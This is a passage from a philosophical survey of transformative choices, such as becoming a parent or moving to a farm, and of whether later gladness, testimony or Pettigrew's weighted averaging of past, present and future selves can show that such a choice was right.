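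Paul has replied that if Harman knew so much in advance, becoming a mother was not a transformative experience for her. This keeps Paul's definition intact, but it means that becoming a parent is a transformative experience for fewer people.

Harman's second argument works even if Joan can't imagine anything. Harman describes a box that many people have opened. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, they are glad they opened it, and they seem to be living more fulfilling lives. Someone who hears this can rationally open the box without knowing what is inside. Similarly, Harman's character Cecile, who cannot picture being a parent, can ask parents and childless people what is good and bad about their lives.

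Paul worries that a person who relies on such reports is not choosing authentically, because they reflect values that are not her own. Chang answers that a person can listen to others and still make up her own mind, for example by refusing to take the risk.

Testimony can solve the problem of knowledge, at least roughly, but it needs help to solve the problem of the judge. If opening the box changes what people care about, their gladness shows that they approve by their new values, as it does with the vampires. Harman adds that they seem to be living more fulfilling lives, and this matters because the listener can judge those lives by her own values. A listener who sees the box's owners spend all day admiring the box might reasonably keep it shut, however glad they are.

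Harman herself warns that the reports can mislead, because a mother who loves her son is right to be glad that he exists but may wrongly conclude that her own life is better than it would have been without him. Harman therefore advises asking people for their reasons. Cecile should discount a mother's report if her only reason is that she would not otherwise have had this boy, and rely on it more if she has weighed what she gained against what she gave up.

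That removes one error, but the careful mother still needs some standard for weighing her gains and losses. Harman assumes that there is a truth about which life would be better for someone, and that a careful mother can know it. If so, we should judge the decision by that truth, and the values of Cecile and the mother are only more or less reliable guides to it. People who doubt that there is such a truth can learn from Harman how to collect verdicts, but not which ones to accept.

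Statistics have the same limit and another of their own, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an argument from Moss (2018). Suppose half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one does not know that her own chance is 50 per cent. She would first have to rule out being in the group that declines, and with a new kind of experience she may not know which groups matter.

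Better surveys could reduce this problem. But suppose a perfect survey of people exactly like Joan found that 90 per cent of the parents would make the same choice again, and so would 90 per cent of the childless. Joan would know almost exactly how she would feel about either choice, but that wouldn't help her decide between them.

### Treating the unknown as ordinary uncertainty

People often make decisions under uncertainty, and perhaps the unknown value of an experience is just another uncertainty. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that a person can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Chang shows how this might work for Mike May, who had an operation in 1999 that restored part of his sight after 43 years of blindness. He could have estimated a 50 per cent chance that seeing would be thrilling, a 35 per cent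 chance that it would be confusing and depressing, a 10 per cent chance that it would be scary, and so on. He had been thrilled, depressed and scared before, so he could have put a rough value on each outcome.

With invented values of 8, -4 and -6, and 0 for the remaining 5 per cent, the expected value of seeing is 4 - 1.4 - 0.6 = 2. Chang adds that most of what mattered to May was not a feeling. He could know in advance that sight would make him less dependent on others and might bring him closer to his wife and children. She thinks this kind of estimate fails only if the experience depends entirely on a capacity no human has ever used, as becoming a vampire might.

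Some of her examples prove less than she needs. She is right that we can know having a child is better than being skinned alive, but that doesn't help Joan, who wants to know whether motherhood would be better than a good childless life. If Joan's rough estimate of the value of motherhood runs from -5 to 10, motherhood could be either better or worse than that life. Joan needs probabilities within that range, and they may be little better than guesses. Even so, this makes her lack of knowledge a matter of degree, and ordinary decision theory has ways of dealing with poor estimates.

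The calculation leaves open whose values the 8, -4 and -6 reflect. May could score confusion by the values he had when he was blind or by those he would have once he could see. Chang discusses this question separately and offers three ways to answer it. A person could use her present preferences, after taking into account what she expects to prefer later. She could use a "master" set of preferences, those of an ideal self who knew all the relevant facts about her life. Or she could follow a rule of putting off the decision or taking it in small steps.

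The first of these is close to Hansson's treatment of changing preferences, in which a person weighs them by her present values. Chang wants to show that the standard theory of rational choice still holds when preferences change, and any coherent answer is enough for that. Her answers are coherent, but they can conflict. For the man who feared becoming dull, informed preferences might have favored staying childless while master preferences favored having a child. In her reply to Ullmann-Margalit, Chang therefore gives the theory more than one standard for judging a choice, but she doesn't say which he should have followed.

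### Choosing as committing

Chang thinks these cases miss a more interesting kind of transformation, in which the choice itself changes the person. Suppose a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her comforts to volunteer in a war zone. Her years there may change her, but in Chang's view, making the choice may already have changed her.

To explain this, Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. A father has a "given" reason to buy his daughter a toy if it would make her feel safe and happy. If he has committed himself to her interests, he also has a "will-based" reason, which exists because of his commitment. Chang holds that commitments can create reasons only when the given reasons don't settle the choice, so a man can't justify jumping off a cliff just by committing himself to it. Given reasons can fail to settle a choice when two options are "on a par", which means that they are comparable,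 but neither is better and they are not equally good. A slightly higher salary would make one of two equally good careers better than the other, but it may not do so if the careers are on a par. The person choosing between them can then commit to one and so give herself a new reason for it.

Commitment does not help with the problem of knowledge. Before Joan can commit, she must compare motherhood with childlessness well enough to see that neither is better, so she still needs the estimates that testimony or probabilities might provide.

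It helps more with the question of who should judge the choice. Old Person's strongest objection was that New Person's approval was a mere side effect of the change, like the effect of a drug. If the man became a father by committing himself to his child, part of New Person's support for the choice comes from something Old Person did on purpose. New Person is then less like a stranger to Old Person and has some claim to speak for both.

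But if the man had committed himself to his friends and his freedom instead, he would have had a new reason to approve of that choice. Commitment can therefore make a choice right without making the alternative wrong. It can do this only if the given reasons were on a par. Old Person and New Person might dispute that, since one counts dullness as a serious loss and the other hardly counts it. Chang holds that the given reasons are facts that do not depend on what either man wills, so she can say that one of the two is mistaken. Like Harman, she then relies on a judge who is neither the earlier person nor the later one. She also accepts that people can turn themselves into someone who would make them cringe at another time of life.

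### Drifting

A person commits at a particular moment, but many people whose lives have changed could not point to one. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can become locked into a marriage or a career through a series of small decisions, without ever making a definite one. They also cite research suggesting that lawbreakers often enter a life of crime this way. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences are gradual and cumulative. For example, two people have coffee and then dinner, and thirty years later neither can imagine having lived without the other.

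When a person's values drift gradually, reviewing decisions one at a time can miss the overall change. Suppose Peter, a nurse who works 35 hours a week, is always willing to work five hours more than he is used to. Each year he adds five hours, and by the end of the year he is used to them and to what the extra money buys. After six years he is working 65 hours. Each increase was acceptable by the values he held at the time, so all six decisions meet the present-values standard, even though anything over 40 hours was too much by the values he started with. The decisions also meet the later-values standard, since Peter now thinks 65 hours is normal.

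Peter can use Hansson's method to spot this problem if he looks far enough ahead. Before he takes his first extra shift, he can imagine a branch in which each increase makes the next seem normal, and judge the whole branch by his current values. If he has good reason to expect this slide, taking the first shift already looks hard to defend, but if he has no reason to expect it, there may be no single decision to blame.

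Peter may still deserve some blame for how he drifted. Ullmann-Margalit thinks some drifters deceive themselves and ignore signs that would be clear to an informed onlooker. A reviewer could then judge Peter's attention over the six years, rather than any one shift, by asking why he never stopped to add up his hours. Peter may find it hard to ask himself this because, unlike people who opt, he never rejected another life that he could compare with his own.

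According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard thinks that becoming a parent is often less abrupt than Paul suggests, because people spend so much time thinking and learning about it beforehand. If so, a couple's values may have begun to change before they decide, and the values they hold when they choose may already be partly those of parents.

This complicates Ullmann-Margalit's most practical advice, which is to break a big decision into small steps that can each be undone. A couple can live together before they marry. A professor offered a chair in a country she has never seen can teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, before she decides whether to accept it. Each step teaches her what the life is like, so the strategy handles the problem of knowledge well. But each step also changes her. She can still go home after the year abroad, but by then some of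 her values will have formed there, and they will influence whether she does.

Unlike a drifter, she knows that the steps may lead to something big, so before she leaves, she can write down what would count as a good reason to come back. If one of those reasons applies a year later but no longer seems good to her, she will know that her values have changed, but she will still have to decide whether to follow the list.

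## Does being glad afterwards show that the choice was right?

Suppose the professor stays abroad and is glad of it ten years later. Many people would take that as proof that she chose well. People also reason this way in advance, deciding to do something because they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this reasoning is good. In her everyday example, she could spend the evening working on a paper or going to a film. She knows that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work.

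By "glad", Harman means a preference and not a feeling. A person is glad she did something if, all things considered, she prefers having done it to what would have happened otherwise. Harman also sets aside gladness that is unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. If a drug made someone ruin her life and feel pleased about it, her pleasure would be no reason to take it. At its most plausible, then, the inference runs:

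1. If I do this, I will be glad I did.
2. My gladness will be reasonable, and will not depend on misleading evidence.
3. So I should do it.

To get from 2 to 3, we need a principle that connects later preferences with present ones. Harman considers one modelled on van Fraassen's reflection rule for beliefs and calls it Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will then be no worse at knowing the facts or judging what is valuable, she should prefer it now. If this were true, it would strongly support the later-values standard, because a decision-maker would have to adopt in advance the verdict of any reasonable and well-informed later self.

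### The young mother and the deaf baby

Harman argues that being glad of a choice afterwards does not show that it was right. In one of her cases, a fourteen-year-old is thinking of conceiving a child. If she does, she will find it harder to get an education and will be less ready to be a mother than she would be later. But she will love the child and will not wish that she had waited.

In another case, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, must decide whether to give him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve and can allow a deaf person to perceive speech. Their deaf friends value the lives they have had. The parents know that if they decline the implant, deafness will shape Stevie's character and friendships, and that they will love the man he becomes and not wish him different. Harman thinks that the girl should wait and that Stevie's parents should choose the implant,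 even though they can all predict that they would reasonably be glad if they chose the opposite.

The young mother can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, and still prefer the world that has this child in it. Harman finds nothing unreasonable in that. A defender of the principle might reply that love will cloud her judgement, but she may see her situation clearly.

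Her explanation is that the mother has become attached to her child, and need not have learned any new facts or become a better judge of what is valuable. At fourteen the mother did not yet love the child, so she did not have this reason to prefer that it exist. Beliefs are different because they are always supposed to be true. If the truth about something stays the same, a person can treat her better-informed later self as an expert on it. But preferences can reasonably depend on attachments, and people become attached to the children and lives they actually have.

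This approval has a different source from the approval in earlier examples. Ana on her farm and the man who became dull came to value a new kind of life, whereas the young mother may keep all her general values and urge her own daughter to wait. She does not wish things had gone differently, but she does not think she chose well. Harman notes that a person can recognise something bad about what she did without wishing, on balance, that she had not done it. In the same way, a mother who used Hansson's method could condemn her decision and remain glad of her child.

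If the girl waits, she will have a different child later and be glad of that choice too. So if being glad afterwards showed that a choice was right, she should both conceive now and wait. Harman argues that, although people often say you can't go wrong in such cases, conceiving at fourteen is still unreasonable because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited.

Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice does not show which choice is right. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet, and whose whole family would be considerably worse off if she had a fifth child. She would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she did not. This raises a difficulty for Bykvist's view that, when a person would favour whichever life she led, the tie is broken by how much she would favour each life while leading it.

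Stevie's case is more controversial because it depends on Harman's view that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear. But Harman also uses the case to answer an argument against curing deaf babies, and her answer doesn't depend on that view. Some deaf adults argue that because they are reasonably glad nobody cured them, nobody should cure deaf babies. Harman accepts that their preference is reasonable but denies that the conclusion follows. Deafness has helped make these adults who they are, which is a reason to value them as they are, but it has not yet shaped a baby. Someone who opposes implants for infants therefore needs an argument about how the children's lives would go.

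Harman still thinks that gladness is often good evidence that the choice was right. If the paper matters more than the film, that explains both why she should work and why she will be glad she did. Gladness is weaker evidence if it comes from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Her example of the second is a recruit who likes challenging authority now, but would learn in the army to respect it and be glad of the change.

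### People who owe their existence to a choice

Stevie will exist whatever his parents decide, but the young mother's child would not have existed if she had waited. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives a sharper example of a choice that affects which child will exist. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm.

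Suppose Deborah does not wait, and her son has a life worth living before he falls ill. He cannot complain that he would have been better off if she had waited, because he would not have existed. Most people still think she should have waited. A choice can seem wrong even though it leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Some conclude that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. Others say that Deborah harms her son by giving him a life with this illness, even though he could not have had a healthier one. A few accept that she does nothing wrong.

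The problem also affects public decisions, because policies can change who meets whom and when they have children. Suppose a government must choose between two energy policies, each of which would lead to an entirely different population of a million people after 150 years. On a scale where any life above 0 is worth living, lives would average 5 under one policy and 8 under the other. Everyone in either population would be glad to be alive, and so glad that the government chose the policy it did. If it chose the worse policy, the people who would have had better lives would never exist to object. Unanimous approval therefore can't show which policy was better.

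Approval of this kind helps to rule out the worst outcomes, because if many people wished they had never been born, that would be strong evidence against the policy. But it cannot remove the complaints of people who already existed when the policy was chosen. In the earlier example of the dam, the displaced families could say that they would have been better off without it. Their grandchildren may owe their existence to the move and be glad of it, but they cannot waive their grandparents' complaint.

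### Wallace on affirmation and regret

If those grandchildren are glad to exist, must they also be glad that the government drove their grandparents out? R. Jay Wallace discusses questions like this in his book *The View from Here* (2013). In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he describes regret and affirmation as negative and positive responses to things we can no longer affect. He argues that when we affirm something, we are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it. Wallace calls this the "affirmation dynamic", as Alan Thomas explains in a review of the book.

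Wallace's first example, as Thomas Nagel notes in the London Review of Books, is the young girl's child. The mother affirms her child's existence, and the child could exist only if she conceived when she did. She is therefore committed to affirming that she conceived then, and cannot regret it on balance. But she can still believe that her decision was unjustified at the time. Wallace and Harman largely agree up to this point.

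Wallace also applies the argument to serious wrongs. Suppose a man's grandparents met in a refugee camp. If he wholeheartedly affirms his own life, Wallace's argument commits him to affirming the war that filled the camp. *Can we intend the past* summarises the idea as the claim that loving something involves something like a willingness to bring about the conditions it needed, including evils nobody should be willing to bring about. Wallace accepts that people may have to affirm things that are "objectively lamentable".

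The man could reply that he loves his life and would still prefer that the war had never happened, even though he would then never have been born. This preference seems coherent, and if the war killed millions, it does not seem especially noble either. Wallace's argument works only if the man's attachment to his life is strong enough to outweigh everything that made it possible. That is plausible for a mother thinking about the year she conceived, but much less so for a grandson thinking about a war.

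Whether Wallace or the man is right, the man's gladness does not justify the war. If Wallace is right, attachments can lead people to affirm real wrongs, so affirming an event doesn't show that it was right. If the man is right, he can be glad of his life and still wish that the war that led to it had not happened.

Wallace's distinction also helps with a case from Bernard Williams's paper "Moral Luck", which Wallace (2016), in *Replies*, says was his starting point. A painter, loosely based on Gauguin, leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams suggested that only success could justify this choice to the painter himself. On Wallace's account, a successful painter may be unable to regret leaving, because he cannot wish his paintings away, but he may still have had no right to go.

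### Choosing for other people

Parents often tell a child who hates piano practice that she will be glad of it one day. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended this reasoning by describing parental control as a wager that children will later see its wisdom. In *Transforming Others*, Dana Howard (2015) examines whether such a prediction can show that it is permissible to treat the child that way.

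Howard first strengthens the prediction by requiring that the child's later approval be reasonable and well informed, and that it cover the decision itself as well as the result. If a father gambles his daughter's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, she may be delighted with the money and still think he was wrong to gamble it.

Even this stronger prediction is not enough. Howard retells the journalist A. J. Liebling's story about an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown said on Paris television that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The father might well have predicted his son's approval, but he obviously should not have done it.

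John Rawls gives a reason to distrust later approval. He describes a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up a philosophical belief and later endorse the treatment, and he thinks this endorsement does nothing to justify what the psychiatrist did. Howard replies that Rawls is too hasty, because piano lessons also help create the love of music that leads a grown pupil to approve of them. Howard thinks it matters more whether the person has her own reasons for approving or whether someone has simply implanted the approval.

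Howard thinks the real mistake is to consider only one option. The clown's father should also have asked how his son would feel if he didn't break the boy's legs. The son would have been glad of that too, and his gladness would have been more trustworthy, since a man whose father has taken away most of his options may persuade himself that he never wanted them. Most people would condemn the father without this argument, but Howard wants one that might persuade a father who sincerely believes that clowning is worth two broken legs.

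Harman would discount the clown's approval for a different reason, which is that the clown may be unable to identify with the man he would otherwise have been. Howard thinks this rule excludes too much, because it would also exclude the gladness of many people whose parents made them learn the piano or go camping. Howard also points out that people can be glad either way even without a deep change. Someone may be glad she spent an evening working on a paper when she would have been just as glad to spend it with an old friend, so her gladness does not show that working was the better choice.

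Howard therefore proposes a stricter test. If someone would reasonably be glad you did something, and would reasonably have regretted it if you hadn't, you are justified in doing it. The test doesn't settle Stevie's case, because Howard expects him to be reasonably glad with or without the implant. Howard concludes only that Stevie's parents have to decide on other grounds, not that both options must be acceptable. Unlike Harman, Howard doubts that deafness is the worse condition, and argues that many of its disadvantages come from the way society treats deaf people. This disagreement is about how well lives go, so predicting whether Stevie will be glad won't resolve it.

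Howard writes mainly about parents, who cannot avoid shaping a child's values. A doctor treating a competent adult is in a weaker position, because the patient already has values. If she refuses a treatment that would change them, the doctor cannot answer her by predicting that she would be grateful afterwards. With an unconscious patient, the doctor has to make some prediction, but he can ask what she would approve of given the values she had before she lost consciousness.

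Governments have even less evidence to rely on, since they decide for millions of people they do not know individually. They can also influence what those people come to approve of.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made later approval part of a test for public policy. They study nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. For example, an employer nudges its staff by enrolling them in a pension plan and letting them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein think nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) divides the cases into three classes.

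- Some people already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages.
- Some people have a problem with self-control and know it. Ted wants to stop smoking, and finally does so when the government puts pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.
- Some people have no settled preference before the nudge, or the nudge changes the one they had. Mary's insurer enrols her in a cheap Bronze health plan, and she likes it. If it had enrolled her in the expensive Gold plan, she would have liked that instead.

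For Luke and Ted, the test works well, because they wanted the result both before and after the nudge. The economist Robert Sugden doubted that many people would admit to problems like Ted's. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 per cent said they did. He calls this survey a preliminary test. Its wording made it easy to agree, because the question began by telling people that many others have such issues. People can also admit to a weakness for cake without wanting the government to help them with it.

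Mary's approval shows much less, since she would approve of either plan. Sunstein says the test still has some use, because it rules out a plan she would dislike. But he accepts that officials also need some direct assessment of her welfare, or evidence about what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He also mentions the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother.

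In Mary's case, we can assess the options directly. Suppose Bronze costs her 2,000 dollars a year, plus 6,000 if she falls seriously ill, and Gold costs 5,000, plus 1,000 if she falls seriously ill. If her chance of serious illness is 20 per cent, Bronze costs her 3,200 a year on average and Gold costs 5,200. Gold would cost her 2,000 less than Bronze in a year of serious illness and 3,000 more in any other year. Unless she is very anxious about large bills, her employer should make Bronze the default, even though she would be just as content with Gold.

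Parenthood is harder to assess in this way. Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges a man to adopt a child, although he would rather stay childless. He bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. It would pass even if officials imagined him fully informed and unbiased, because his approval comes from his new attachment, not from a mistake. Pettigrew describes the test as a third-person version of the inference Harman criticises. He thinks asking people both before and after the nudge would not fix the test, and he develops a replacement that combines their values at different times.

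Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think a direct assessment of welfare may be able to settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the goods can be compared. But the original test was attractive partly because it let officials rely on people's own judgement of what was good for them. Officials lose that advantage if they must decide whether parents or childless people have better lives. Mary's employer has to choose a default or make its staff pick a plan, but a government can often refrain from nudging people towards parenthood.

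### When regret is better evidence

Gladness is evidence that a choice was right only to the extent that people are more often glad after right choices than after wrong ones. Suppose people are glad after 90 per cent of right choices about how to spend an evening and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If Harman's choice had an even chance of being right, learning that she is glad raises that chance to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent.

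Now suppose that people who have a child are glad after 98 per cent of right choices and 90 per cent of wrong ones, because nearly all of them love their children. If the choice had an even chance of being right, learning that a parent is glad raises that chance to only 0.98/(0.98 + 0.90), or about 52 per cent. Learning that a parent regrets the choice lowers it to about 17 per cent, because regret is five times as common after wrong choices (10 per cent) as after right ones (2 per cent). These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. When a choice makes almost everyone approve of it, approval is weak evidence that it was right, and the rare cases of regret can be much stronger evidence that it was wrong.

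If a man who entered a monastery at twenty regrets it at fifty, we should take his regret seriously, because he has it despite the influence of monastic life on his values. Regret about turning down an option can also be informative. If a woman who never entered a convent wishes that she had, living in one cannot have produced her wish, although she may be imagining that life as better than it is.

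Some regret is no better than gladness as evidence of whether a choice was right. An investor who turned down shares that later soared may only be regretting his bad luck. Howard mentions Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth* who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. He can't use his regret to decide between them, because he would feel it in either case.

Harman also considers a principle very close to Howard's test, that a person should do something if she would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not having done it. Harman is not sure that this is true. Just as love can make it reasonable to be glad of a wrong choice, some aversion might make it reasonable to regret a right one. She looks for an example involving torture but does not find a convincing one. A better candidate may be a woman who rightly reports her violent brother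 to the police. She may never be able to prefer having reported him, and she might have been glad if she had kept quiet. If both attitudes are reasonable, the principle wrongly implies that she should protect him.

Asking someone what she would advise a stranger to do is often more useful than asking whether she is glad of her own choice. A mother who conceived at fourteen loves her child, but she does not love the child that another fourteen-year-old might have, so her love gives her no reason to recommend conceiving at that age. Asking about a stranger removes the influence of a particular attachment but not that of changed values, since a convert who is glad of her faith will probably recommend it to everyone.

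## Can the values of different times be combined into one verdict?

When a convert looks back, both her new faith and the values she gave up for it seem relevant to whether she was right to convert. A natural response is to give each some weight. Pettigrew (2018) develops this idea in the most detail in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves.

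Pettigrew came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. He preferred to remain childless but knew that fatherhood might change his preference, and he decided not to adopt. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (2023), he compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that rotates among colleagues.

### The weighted average

Economists and philosophers who study social choice ask how a group should combine its members' preferences. The simplest methods use only each member's ranking of the options. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no such method can always meet three modest conditions: the group prefers one option to another if every member does, no member dictates the result, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two. Pettigrew also objects that people can arrive at the same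 ranking from very different beliefs and values. He therefore combines the strengths of people's preferences, using this formula:

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Here s is a possible course of events, including any changes in the person's values. U₁(s) is how much her first self values that course of events, U₂(s) is how much her second self values it, and so on. The weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. To evaluate an option a, she multiplies each U(s) by its probability if she chooses a, and adds up the results:

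V(a) = Σ P_a(s) × U(s)

She should choose the option with the highest V. V uses her present probabilities because her beliefs at every age aim at the truth, and her present beliefs can already allow for what she expects to think later. Pettigrew holds that values have no such common aim. A later self could therefore complain if she ignored its values, but not if she used her best estimate of the facts.

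Ana now scores staying in the city at 6 and moving to the farm at 4. Moving would change her values, and she would then score them at 2 and 8. Let w be the weight on her present self and 1 − w the weight on her later self. If she stays, her values don't change, so the weighted average is 6. If she moves, it is 4w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 4w. Moving therefore has the higher average when w is less than one half. The 2 is not used in either average, because she would give city life that score only after leaving the city.

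The result changes if Ana isn't sure that the farm will change her. If q is the chance that it does, moving is worth 4 + 4q(1 − w), which is more than 6 only if q(1 − w) is more than one half. If w, the weight on her present self, is a quarter, she would need to be more than two-thirds sure of the change.

Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should be no further from anyone's values than it has to be. Suppose three friends rate an evening of darts at 3, 6 and 9. A group score of 1 would be a poor compromise, because 3 is closer to all of their ratings. He shows that whenever a compromise is not a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to everyone's values, provided we measure distance between sets of values as we do between points in space. This supports averaging but does not determine the weights, so Ana's score for moving could be anything from 4 to 8.

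### Simpler answers

Pettigrew first considers whether people's basic values really change at all. Suppose a woman enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend offers on Monday to bring her ice cream on Friday, she should ask for chocolate. She wants the pleasure of eating all week, and only the flavour that provides it changes. Pettigrew accepts this account of tastes, which also explains why a man should not pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park at ninety, however much he would enjoy it today.

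He doesn't think it works for deeper changes. If Ana has one value that never changes, it is probably a wish to live in ways she approves of at the time, so each moment of her life should be scored by the values she holds then. But imagine a writer who longs to have written a novel for as long as she is working on it, and stops caring once she has finished. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it seems rational for her to write the book. Scoring each moment separately also makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Ana would have to move if moving scored 8 and staying scored 6, however strange her later self seemed to her now.

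The same objection applies to Bykvist's way of breaking ties, if Ana uses it to make decisions. Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves*, which Pettigrew considers the closest work to his own, compares lives by how much a person would favour each one while leading it. For Ana, this is the same as setting w at 0. Nobody needs to choose weights, and the method can settle some self-frustrating choices, such as the earlier one between lives scored at -2 and 6.

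A defender of Bykvist could say that a life goes well or badly for the person living it, whatever she thought of it beforehand. That is plausible as a view of well-being. But Ana also has to decide what to do, and if her present values have no weight in that decision, it is hard to see in what sense she holds them.

Second-order preferences can help a person choose between values, but they don't always settle which values should count. Pettigrew describes a serious man who would like to be a little more frivolous. This second-order preference gives him a reason to spend more time with a witty friend, whose company could make him more frivolous. But second-order preferences can change along with first-order ones, as they did for the man who feared that fatherhood would make him dull. And when the two conflict, it isn't obvious which should change. Someone who wishes he preferred Handel to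 television talent shows could learn to like Handel, or he could stop being a snob about television.

The last alternative is that there is a single true scale of value. On this view, a woman who gives up music for particle physics has changed her mind about which is more valuable, and she can treat her opinions at different times as evidence about their true value. Pettigrew finds this solution temptingly simple but rejects it because it requires too many facts about value. He agrees that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but he doubts that there is a fact about whether physics is better than music, let alone exactly how much better.

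He also allows that objectivism could take a looser form, without a single exact scale. On this view, the facts might rule out some of a person's later values, and she would average the rest. Harman needs only a moderate version for her claim that a fourteen-year-old would have a better life if she waited to have a child.

### Are the scores on the same scale?

Like Bykvist's tie-break, the average requires Ana's present and later scores to be on the same scale. Multiplying both later scores by the same positive number changes none of her later preferences, even between gambles, but it can change which option has the higher average.

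| Later scores for city and farm | Average for moving | When moving beats staying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 8 − 4w | w below 1/2 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | never |
| 4 and 16 | 16 − 12w | w below 5/6 |

With the later scores halved, Ana should stay even if she gives almost no weight to her present self. So she needs a reason to choose one row over the others before she can use the average.

Pettigrew measures the strength of a preference by the risks a person would take to satisfy it. Suppose Ana now thinks moving to the farm is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best life she can imagine and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. If the best life scores 10 and the worst 0, the farm scores 4. But the 10 and the 0 are arbitrary, like the numbers given to freezing and boiling on a temperature scale. Her later self could measure her own preferences the same way, but neither self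 would know how the two scales compare.

We could give everyone's worst outcome a 0 and everyone's best a 1. Pettigrew objects that if a man keeps imagining new and more horrible tortures, each becomes his new worst outcome, so the score he gives to a lemon ice cream keeps rising, though he values it no more than before. The rule would also favour staying in Ana's case. If the city and the farm were the only outcomes she could rank, staying would average 1 and moving 1 − w, so she should stay unless her present self had no weight.

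John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining being each of them in turn. Ana could try to imagine being her later self, but Paul's work on transformative experience gives reasons to doubt she could do it accurately. Another approach is to look for things that matter equally to both selves. The later Ana might report that she likes chocolate ice cream as much as before. But she now values her life differently, so the most she can mean is that the ice cream adds the same amount to it. This fixes the size of a unit but not the zero point. If we subtract 4 from both of her later scores, she still prefers the farm by 6, but moving averages 4 and never wins.

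Pettigrew's own solution is to compare changes over time with differences at one time. Ana used to value city life 2 points more than farm life. If she judges that farm life has since risen in her estimation by twice that difference, it has risen by 4, from 4 to 8. A similar judgement about the city would fix the rest of the later scale.

These judgements give the choice between the rows some meaning. If her later scores are 2 and 8, Ana has come to like the farm much more. If they are 1 and 4, she likes the farm exactly as much as before and only likes the city less. In that second case, she has lost a life she liked by moving and gained nothing she values more than she used to, so it makes sense that the average favours staying. But the later Ana would have to remember accurately how much she once liked the city, and the present Ana has to predict the comparison before she moves. She can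 ask people who have made the move whether they came to love the country or stopped enjoying the city, though their answers may be rough.

### How much past selves count

Ana's calculation left out her past values. Many philosophers think that is right, and Richard Brandt found it strange that anyone would decide what to do partly by what he wanted ten years ago. Parfit's example of his own lost wish to be a poet seems to support Brandt.

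Pettigrew thinks past values can matter if earlier selves made sacrifices. He starts with Roshni, a young woman whose grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her. The grandmother, who has now died, wanted her to go to university but never said so. Roshni is leaning slightly against going, and it seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Pettigrew compares her with Blandine, who spent years practising music at the expense of her friendships and studied hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. She has a university place because of those sacrifices, so he thinks she may give some weight to the life as a musician that they were for.

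Unlike Blandine, though, Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's past selves held on to its values for as long as it existed. This reply works only if we take talk of selves quite literally. If Blandine is one person who changed her mind, she made the sacrifices herself and can presumably release herself from any obligation they created.

Pettigrew goes further and argues that people who benefit from certain sacrifices can have a duty to give weight to the wishes of those who made the sacrifices. Robert Nozick objected to such principles, arguing that nobody can throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that a duty can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He also limits the duty to benefits that are just. For example, parents may take second jobs to pay for their daughter's place at an expensive school. If the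 place helps her because employers discriminate by class, she has no duty to give weight to her parents' preferences.

The weight given to past selves matters when judging a past decision because the person who made it is by then a past self. Suppose Ana always gives her current self a weight of 0.6. When she chooses, moving averages 5.6 and staying averages 6, so she should stay. If she moves anyway and looks back years later, her self on the farm gets 0.6 and the self who chose gets 0.4. Moving then averages 6.4, so she concludes that it was the better choice.

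Averaging therefore gives a single verdict only if every self uses the same weights. Pettigrew doesn't require that. He thinks a rule of equal weights would alienate some people from their own decisions, and he allows each self to favour the selves it is most closely connected to, for example through shared memories or values. A person whose weights shift may pay to make a plan and later pay again to undo it, but he denies that being open to such losses makes her irrational. Shifting weights may be acceptable in a theory of how to decide, but they mean the earlier and later Ana can both average correctly and still disagree about whether she should have moved.

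### Who sets the weights?

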